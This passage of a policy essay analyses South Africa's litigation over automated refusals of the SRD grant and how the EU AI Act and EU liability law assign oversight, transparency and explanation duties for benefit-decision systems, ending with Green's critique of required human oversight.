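The appeal tribunal had the authority to reverse a refusal, and its members were professionals from outside SASSA and the department, according to The Citizen. But Regulation 6(c) prohibited an appellant from submitting anything SASSA had not received with the application. The online form didn't let applicants upload extra documents, so in practice the tribunal had the applicants' answers on the form and the results of the checks.

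The woman with the loan could have reported on the form that she had received R700. She could not have attached a note from her neighbour or sent one later. The tribunal would have compared the same two figures, R700 and R624, and reached the same result. The government's lawyers conceded in the High Court that the appeal was too narrow to allow further evidence.

The tribunal lacked control whether or not anyone put pressure on it. Its independence could protect a member who wanted to disagree with SASSA, but gave that member no reason to disagree in a particular case. Repeating the comparison can catch arithmetic mistakes, which computers rarely make, but the errors that mattered were in the databases and in what SASSA counted as income.

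The government's lawyer, Herman van Eeden, told the Supreme Court of Appeal that refused applicants learn the reason and can update the database concerned, and that the tribunal then checks the information it receives from the databases (Roberts, 2026, *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal*). This helps when a record is wrong, but not when a correct record has an innocent explanation.

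| Reason for the wrong refusal | Same data again | Database corrected first | New evidence allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A database lists a job the applicant has lost | Refused again | Can succeed | Can succeed with a dismissal letter |
| The bank check counted a loan | Refused again | No help, because the deposit is real | Can succeed with proof of the loan |
| The bank check counted a relative's money | Refused again | No help, because the deposit is real | Can succeed with the relative's statement |

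The claimants' lawyer, Jason Brickhill, told the court that the tribunal receives about a million appeals a month and refuses 99 per cent of them. On those figures, it corrects at most about 10,000 errors a month. By contrast, most appeals succeed in Medicare Advantage, where doctors can add medical records. The tribunal's high refusal rate doesn't prove that the refusals are wrong, because people who clearly don't qualify may appeal every month.

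The department's director of appeals, John Mokoele, saw the low chance of success as evidence of good checks. "Most appellants now realise that even appealing may not yield positive results", he told The Citizen. But a tribunal that relies on the same checks would reject most appeals whether the checks were good or bad.

The government did not oppose a wider appeal and argued that one would also resolve conflicts between the bank and the databases. But hearing a million appeals a month properly, at ten minutes each, would take about 167,000 hours, or the full-time work of more than 1,000 people. Twala also worried that applicants would wait too long for a result. They need the grant for food, and a payment that arrives months late cannot replace the meals they missed.

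It would be easier to ask applicants about an unusual deposit before refusing the grant, and their answers would give SASSA information it now lacks. IEJ and SERI (2022), the institute and its lawyers, went further and recommended that applicants' own information take precedence over the automated checks. Applicants could then easily lie about a wage, unless SASSA investigated a sample of their explanations.

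### The government's case

The government's strongest argument is the scale of the grant. About 15 million people are on its system, and van Eeden said that replacing the automated process with human decisions would cause "administrative paralysis", according to GroundUp's *Judges grill Treasury on SRD grant*. Brickhill answered that in-person applications would only be an extra option for the minority who cannot apply online. This answers the concern about access well, but it doesn't explain how SASSA could check millions of incomes without the banks.

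SASSA awards the grant month by month, so recent information matters. Somebody who starts a job in May might no longer qualify in June, and a bank record is more recent than an employment database that is two years out of date. Monthly decisions can also harm applicants, because a single unusual deposit can take away the grant even if they are just as poor over the year.

On fraud, Treasury argued that no other method could prove an individual's income as reliably as the bank check, and that without it SASSA would pay people who don't need the grant. The check can expose an applicant who hides a regular wage, but it can't distinguish that applicant from someone who received a loan of the same size. It is therefore more useful for deciding whom to question than whom to refuse.

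The budget is the most contentious reason. Treasury told the High Court that not counting other deposits as income could cost up to an extra R60 billion a year. The government estimated that 18.3 million people had incomes below the limit, but budgeted for only 10.5 million. Twala concluded that the checks had the "ulterior purpose" of excluding eligible people to save money. Treasury denied this and said the safeguards were meant to exclude people who did not qualify.

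The department had said in 2022 that it introduced the bank check to keep within its budget. That alone doesn't prove the judge's conclusion, because a check can save money by correctly refusing ineligible people. The stronger evidence is that the government kept using databases it knew were wrong. Wrong refusals also reduced spending, so nobody responsible for the budget had a financial reason to correct them.

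Responsibility within the government was unclear too. The social development minister has the authority to write the regulations, but the finance minister must agree to the spending. Twala ruled that this requirement did not let the finance minister dictate regulations to reduce the number of recipients. He also criticised the department and SASSA, which ran the system, for leaving Treasury to answer much of the case.

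Brickhill argued that a government that cannot afford the grant should tighten the eligibility criteria openly. A lower income limit would still exclude poor people, but they could see the rule and Parliament could debate it. When SASSA refuses someone because of an old database entry, the government saves the same R370 without having to defend excluding that person.

### The Supreme Court of Appeal

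Twala himself gave the government permission to appeal in March 2025 because of the case's "complexity and seriousness" (Damons, 2025, *Treasury and SASSA granted leave to appeal ruling on SRD grant*). The Supreme Court of Appeal heard the appeal on 25 August 2026.

The judges pressed the government on online-only applications. Judge Pieter Meyer asked why SASSA's offices could not help people who could not afford a phone. The government pointed to self-service kiosks, call centres and outreach programmes. Brickhill replied that the kiosks were only being piloted at some offices.

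The Global Center on AI Governance, which took part as a friend of the court, argued that applicants refused by an automated check need individual reasons they can understand. The woman with the loan would then learn which deposit took her over R624, but this would not help her on appeal if the tribunal refused to consider her neighbour's note.

Treasury's lawyer, Gilbert Marcus, argued that the High Court had intruded on the government's power to decide how to spend public money. He said the changes the claimants want would cost between R93 billion and R139 billion a year, according to GroundUp, though Roberts gives the upper figure as R109 billion. In October, Treasury estimated that upholding the ruling would raise the grant's annual cost from about R36 billion to R74 billion, according to allAfrica's *SRD Grant Extended for Another Year, Minister Announces* (2026). Most of this dispute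 concerns the size of the grant and the income limit. Letting appellants explain a deposit would cost much less, and the government had already conceded that the appeal process needed to change.

The government has extended the grant until March 2028 and written a permanent income support policy to replace it. But Treasury insisted that the department wait for the judgment before seeking further approval. If the court rules against the regulations, the department will have to revise that policy as well.

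## How the EU AI Act divides duties between vendor, deploying organisation and reviewer

The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, tries to settle who has which duties before an organisation starts using a system. In South Africa, by contrast, judges are still deciding, years after the first refusals, what evidence an appeal tribunal should be able to consider. The Act's strictest duties concern "high-risk" systems, including those that help public authorities decide who is eligible for essential benefits. Most of these duties will not apply until 2 December 2027.

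In a hypothetical example, a city buys such a system to assess claims for housing benefit. The vendor trained it on past claims. It scores each new claim from 0 to 100 for how likely the claimant is to be ineligible, and recommends approval or refusal. A caseworker then decides. One claimant, a self-employed cleaner whose earnings vary from month to month, gets a refusal.

The Act would probably not cover some of the simplest programs that refuse people benefits. It defines an AI system as one that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" (artificialintelligenceact.eu), whereas Spain's BOSCO and South Africa's bank check seem to apply only rules that people wrote. A vendor can also classify a benefits system as not high-risk if the system performs only a narrow or preparatory task and does not profile people. The vendor of the city's system could not use this exception,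 because the system evaluates each claimant's circumstances.

### What the vendor must tell the city

Article 13 requires the vendor to make the system transparent enough for the city to interpret its output and use it appropriately. According to the text in RGPD's *Article 13*, the system must come with instructions that are complete, correct and clear. These must cover, among other things:

- the system's purpose and its measured accuracy
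- known circumstances in which it could cause harm
- where appropriate, how well it works for particular groups
- how reviewers should interpret and oversee it.

The accuracy figures for particular groups may matter most to the cleaner. Suppose the vendor tested the system on 10,000 claims and it judged 92 per cent of them correctly. It could have judged 94 per cent of the 9,000 claims from employees correctly, but only 74 per cent of the 1,000 from self-employed people. A city that sees only the overall figure has no reason to check the cleaner's claim with extra care.

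The city can demand the instructions, but Article 13 does not entitle it to the source code, the training data or the full technical documentation. Regulators can obtain the documentation and, under stricter conditions, the code. The city can still test the system by comparing its recommendations with the right answers for past claims. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amendment passed in July 2026, makes such tests easier by letting organisations that use high-risk systems process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, when strictly necessary to find and correct bias.

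### Designing the system for oversight

Under Article 14, the vendor must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. The vendor must build in some safeguards where technically feasible and identify others for the city to put in place. It must also enable caseworkers to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse a recommendation, stop the system, and remain aware of automation bias.

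Awareness alone is weak protection. In the American résumé experiment, people who thought poorly of the AI's recommendations were still influenced by them. Screen layout may help more. One version could show the cleaner's invoices and ask the caseworker for a provisional decision before revealing the score. Another could open with "Refuse" and a confirm button, and hide the option to disagree behind three menus. Both let the caseworker override the system, but the vendor would struggle to defend the second as effective oversight.

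The city may not know whether the vendor tested the screen with real caseworkers. For benefits systems, the vendor assesses whether its own product complies with the Act, and no outside body has to approve it. Article 14 does not expressly require a trial in which caseworkers face wrong recommendations. The city can make such a trial a condition of the contract, which is easier to do before it has paid.

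### When the city becomes the vendor

The law firm Taylor Wessing points out that a deploying organisation can also become a provider under Article 25 if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes another system's purpose in a way that makes it high-risk. The city would then take over the vendor's duties, including those on documentation and design.

Suppose the city uses a general-purpose chatbot to assess housing claims. The chatbot's maker did not intend it for this, so the city becomes the provider of a high-risk system. The maker must normally cooperate and supply the necessary information and technical access, subject to protection for its trade secrets, but it has no such duty if it clearly ruled out high-risk uses. The city could then be accountable for a model it cannot inspect.

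Even a specialist vendor may depend on another company's model. Article 25 requires the two companies to agree in writing on the information and access the vendor needs to comply, though many free and open-source components are exempt. The city is not a party to that agreement and has no general right to read it, so it should ask the vendor which parts of the system it cannot examine. Since the 2026 amendment, failing to cooperate or to make such an agreement can also lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover (for a large company, whichever is higher).

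### The caseworker and the notice to the claimant

The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the city's duties. The city must follow the vendor's instructions, monitor the system and assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". To the extent that it controls the input data, it must make sure they are relevant and sufficiently representative.

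These requirements cover much of operational control, but they don't mention time or freedom from penalty. A court or regulator could treat both as part of "necessary support". However, Article 26 also leaves the city free to organise its own resources when it implements the vendor's oversight measures. A trained caseworker with full authority who must decide 200 claims in a seven-and-a-half-hour day has two minutes and 15 seconds for each, which may not be enough time to open the cleaner's invoices.

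The city must tell the cleaner that it uses a high-risk system on her claim, even if the system only assists the caseworker. This gives her a reason to ask about the system's role, which many of Uber's drivers lacked. But this duty does not require the city to tell her the score or the reasons for it.

The city must also keep the system's automatic logs for a suitable period of at least six months, to the extent that it controls them. An appeal can easily last longer, so a city that deletes the logs after six months may destroy the best evidence of what the caseworker saw. If the logs are on the vendor's servers, the contract should let the city retrieve them.

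Under Article 26, if the city has reason to think that the system poses a risk even when used as instructed, it must inform the vendor and the regulator and suspend use of the system. Successful appeals could provide such a reason, but only if the people who handle them tell those who monitor the system. A practitioner writing for IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that many deployers mistake their duties under this article for "the vendor's job".

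### The impact assessment

Article 27 requires the city to assess the system's effects on fundamental rights before first using it. The assessment must describe how and how often the city will use the system, who might be affected, the risks to them, how people will oversee the system, and what the city will do if something goes wrong, including how it will handle complaints.

Private companies have this duty only if they provide public services or use AI for certain decisions about credit or insurance, so an ordinary employer that screens job applicants does not have it.

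The city needs the vendor's instructions in order to identify the risks, and it may rely on an assessment the vendor has already made. If the vendor never measured errors for self-employed people, the city could repeat the omission without noticing. It can avoid this by testing the system on several hundred old claims from self-employed people before putting it into use.

The city sends the result to the regulator but does not need the regulator's approval. As a public authority, it must also register its use of the system in an EU database and include a summary of the assessment. The cleaner or a charity could use that summary to check whether the city considered people with irregular incomes.

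### The explanation under Article 86

The European Commission's *Article 86* gives the cleaner a right to an explanation if:

- the city decided "on the basis of the output" of a high-risk system
- the decision has legal effects for her or affects her similarly significantly
- she considers the effect harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights.

The duty applies even if the decision isn't solely automated, so the city cannot avoid it simply because a caseworker signed the refusal. But the city might argue that the caseworker ignored the score and decided independently. The article doesn't specify how much the output must have contributed to the decision, and the cleaner cannot see how the caseworker reached it. The logs could help settle the matter, particularly if they record what the caseworker opened before deciding.

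The city owes her "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. "A caseworker assessed your claim with digital support" explains neither. This version would tell her much more:

> Our system rated your claim 81 out of 100 for likely ineligibility, mainly because your income varies. A caseworker then added up your invoices for the past year. Your income was €900 above the limit, so we refused your claim.

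The cleaner can now check the €900, and she knows what to prove if the caseworker counted an invoice that a client never paid. The city can write this letter only if it knows why the system gave her a score of 81. Article 13 requires the vendor to describe the system's capacity to explain its output only "where applicable", so a city that wants reasons for every score should demand them in the contract. Article 86 gives the cleaner no right to question the vendor directly.

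The right doesn't cover systems used as safety components of critical infrastructure, such as water or electricity supply, and EU or national law can restrict it for other uses. It applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right. If software alone had refused the cleaner, she could rely instead on the GDPR's right to an explanation, as CK did over her phone contract.

AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, published an argument that Article 86 may have limited practical effect because the GDPR already provides a similar right and Article 86 covers only high-risk systems. The restriction to high-risk systems is a serious limitation. But Article 86 adds to the GDPR right where a person really took part in the decision, because the GDPR's special rules on explaining automated decisions may not apply there.

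The consumer organisation BEUC (2026) sensibly insists that explanations under Article 86 must enable people to challenge decisions effectively, but the article creates no appeal, sets no deadline for the explanation and does not require anyone to reconsider the refusal. To challenge the refusal, the cleaner needs the ordinary appeal procedure in her country's benefits law. She can also complain to the regulator under Article 85, but the regulator enforces the Act and does not award housing benefit.

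The city may face few consequences for refusing to explain a decision. The Act's fines of €15 million or 3 per cent apply to breaches of Article 26, but not to breaches of Article 27 or 86. Each EU country sets its own penalties for breaching those two articles, and can decide to what extent, if any, its regulators may fine public authorities.

### When the duties apply

The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026. Parliament and the Council postponed them because technical standards and national regulators were not ready.

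| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | The Act in general, including, on a literal reading, Article 86 |
| 2 December 2027 | Articles 13, 14 and 25 to 27 for systems such as the city's |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

The start date of Article 86, which gives a right to an explanation, is open to argument. The amendment postpones only the first three sections of Chapter III, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX. FPF (2026), a privacy think tank, notes that the general start date did not change for provisions without dates of their own. On a literal reading, Article 86 has therefore applied since August 2026.

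But the rules that classify a system as high-risk are among those postponed. The amended Article 111 also exempts systems that were on the market before December 2027 unless their design changes significantly. Those intended for public authorities have until 2030 to comply. Every system in use today predates December 2027, so the city has a good argument that the cleaner cannot rely on Article 86 yet.

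The exemption could last much longer in the private sector. According to the amendment's preamble, if a vendor has lawfully sold one copy of a system before the deadline, later copies of the same model are also exempt as long as the design stays the same. An employer could therefore buy an old screening tool in 2029 without taking on the new duties. The exemption also gives vendors a reason to delay significant improvements, including those that would make oversight easier.

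### Who pays for the harm

The AI Act contains no right to compensation. In 2022 the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make it easier to sue over harm caused by AI, but in February 2025 it announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it expected no agreement.

Under the proposal, courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. If a claimant proved certain kinds of fault, courts could have presumed that the fault caused the AI's harmful output. The Commission said the proposal would make it easier to get compensation for harms such as discrimination in recruitment.

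It might not have helped the cleaner, though. According to the proposal's preamble, the directive did not need to cover harm from a human decision for which the AI had only provided information or advice, because such harm was no harder to trace than any other human mistake. The experiments on reviewers make this doubtful, because people often can't tell how far a recommendation influenced them. The city could have argued that the directive didn't apply because its caseworker had made the decision.

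The revised Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, became law and covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It counts software as a product and treats its developer as the manufacturer. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the vendor was careless.

The directive also helps claimants get evidence. Once they show that their claim is plausible, the court can order the defendant to disclose necessary and proportionate evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the defendant refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective, though the defendant can try to rebut this. The court can also presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the damage, if the claimant shows that this is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove.

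But the directive covers only certain kinds of damage.

| Harm | Can the person claim from the vendor under the directive? |
|---|---|
| A defective treatment system injures a patient | Yes |
| Defective software destroys someone's private photographs | Yes, for the resulting financial loss |
| A wrong score costs a claimant €400 a month in benefit | No, because the loss is purely financial |
| A biased ranking costs an applicant a job | No, because discrimination alone is not covered |

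A claimant who developed a medically recognised psychological illness after a refusal might argue that the system injured her. She would still have to show that the system was defective under the directive, which defines defectiveness in terms of safety, and that the defect caused her illness.

The people who most need the rules on evidence therefore often cannot use them. For a lost benefit, the cleaner would have to claim against the city under her country's public liability rules, or seek compensation under the GDPR if somebody processed her data unlawfully. Rejected applicants can use discrimination law, usually against the employer, though American courts are considering whether Workday can be directly liable as the employers' agent. The city may be able to recover its losses from the vendor, but only as far as their contract allows.

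### Green's case against required human oversight

All these duties rest on the assumption that a properly supported caseworker can correct the system. Green (2022) disputes this in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, which surveys 41 laws, guidelines and other documents on such oversight, including the 2021 proposal for the AI Act. Of these, 20 restricted solely automated decisions, 14 stressed that officials must keep their discretion, and 7 required oversight to be "meaningful".

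Green first objects that most evidence shows people cannot do what these policies expect. They follow bad recommendations and override good ones, and explanations can make them trust a wrong recommendation more. In London, police officers judged a facial recognition system's matches correct three times as often as they actually were. Green acknowledges that Allegheny County's hotline staff caught many errors, but considers them an exception.

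His second objection is that required oversight makes a bad system look safe and shifts the blame for its errors. When Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a wrong facial recognition match, the technology companies and the police chief blamed the investigators, even though the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. Green accepts that the investigators could have done better, but argues that those who chose the system were more responsible.

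The AI Act could allow something similar in the city. The vendor could show that its screen had an override button, and the city could show that it had trained the caseworker to use it. Each would have evidence that it had done its duty, and the caseworker, who had two minutes for the cleaner's claim, would take the blame. But the cleaner's lawyer could also use the Act against the vendor and the city, because it requires the vendor to design for effective oversight and the city to provide support. How much this helps depends on how strictly regulators interpret "effective" and "support".

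Green would move the main check earlier, through what he calls institutional oversight. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all. The more individual judgment a decision needs, and the less reliable the algorithm, the smaller its role should be. The city might let software add up a claimant's income but have a caseworker decide whether the claimant faces exceptional hardship.

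The agency would also need evidence that its staff can oversee the algorithm and that using it improves their decisions. Green proposes testing the arrangement with members of the public in a laboratory, then with the staff who would use it, and monitoring it after launch. Finally, the public or an elected body would have to approve the plan. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already requires city council approval for surveillance technology.

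Article 27 requires the city to describe the risks and its plans for oversight before it starts using the system. But the city can complete this assessment without testing whether its caseworkers catch errors, and it doesn't need anyone's approval.

A small city may be unable to afford the two rounds of experiments in Green's proposal, although several cities could share the cost. An elected council might approve a harsh system because benefit claimants have few votes. His proposal also doesn't cover private employers and lenders, whose decisions can do as much damage.

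### What evidence would decide between them

A defender of the Act can reply that Green's evidence comes largely from badly designed arrangements, and that Article 14 obliges the vendor to improve the design. Green himself mentions evidence that people use an algorithm better if they make a provisional decision before seeing its recommendation. But he doubts that better design or training can fully solve the problem, because overseers have to find mistakes in a system their employer adopted for being more accurate than they are.

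To test this, researchers could take 1,000 old claims for which independent experts had already established the right answers, and assign them at random to different ways of deciding. The table gives two invented sets of results.

| Who decides | Wrong decisions if better design works | Wrong decisions if it barely helps |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers without the system | 80 | 80 |
| The system alone | 100 | 100 |
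| Caseworkers with an ordinary screen | 90 | 90 |
| Caseworkers with a screen designed for oversight | 60 | 88 |

The first set of results would support the defenders of Article 14. The second would show that the city would make fewer mistakes without the system, even though caseworkers catch some of the system's errors. The Joint Research Centre's experiment doesn't settle the question, because its recruiters and bankers had no further records to check a recommendation against.

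The researchers should repeat the test after a year of ordinary work. Judges in Kentucky changed how they used a risk tool over time, and caseworkers may stop reading the invoices once they have seen the system get several hundred claims right. The researchers should also give the caseworkers their normal number of claims, since a good design could fail under a workload the vendor never tested.

An experiment on accuracy cannot test Green's claim about blame or show whether a system with accurate predictions is unjust. To study blame, researchers would need to follow what happens after organisations discover serious errors. They could compare how often investigators examine the vendor's design, the city's decision to buy the system and the caseworkers' targets with how often only the caseworkers are disciplined. Article 26 requires organisations to report serious incidents to the vendor and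 the regulator, so regulators could begin collecting this information with those reports.
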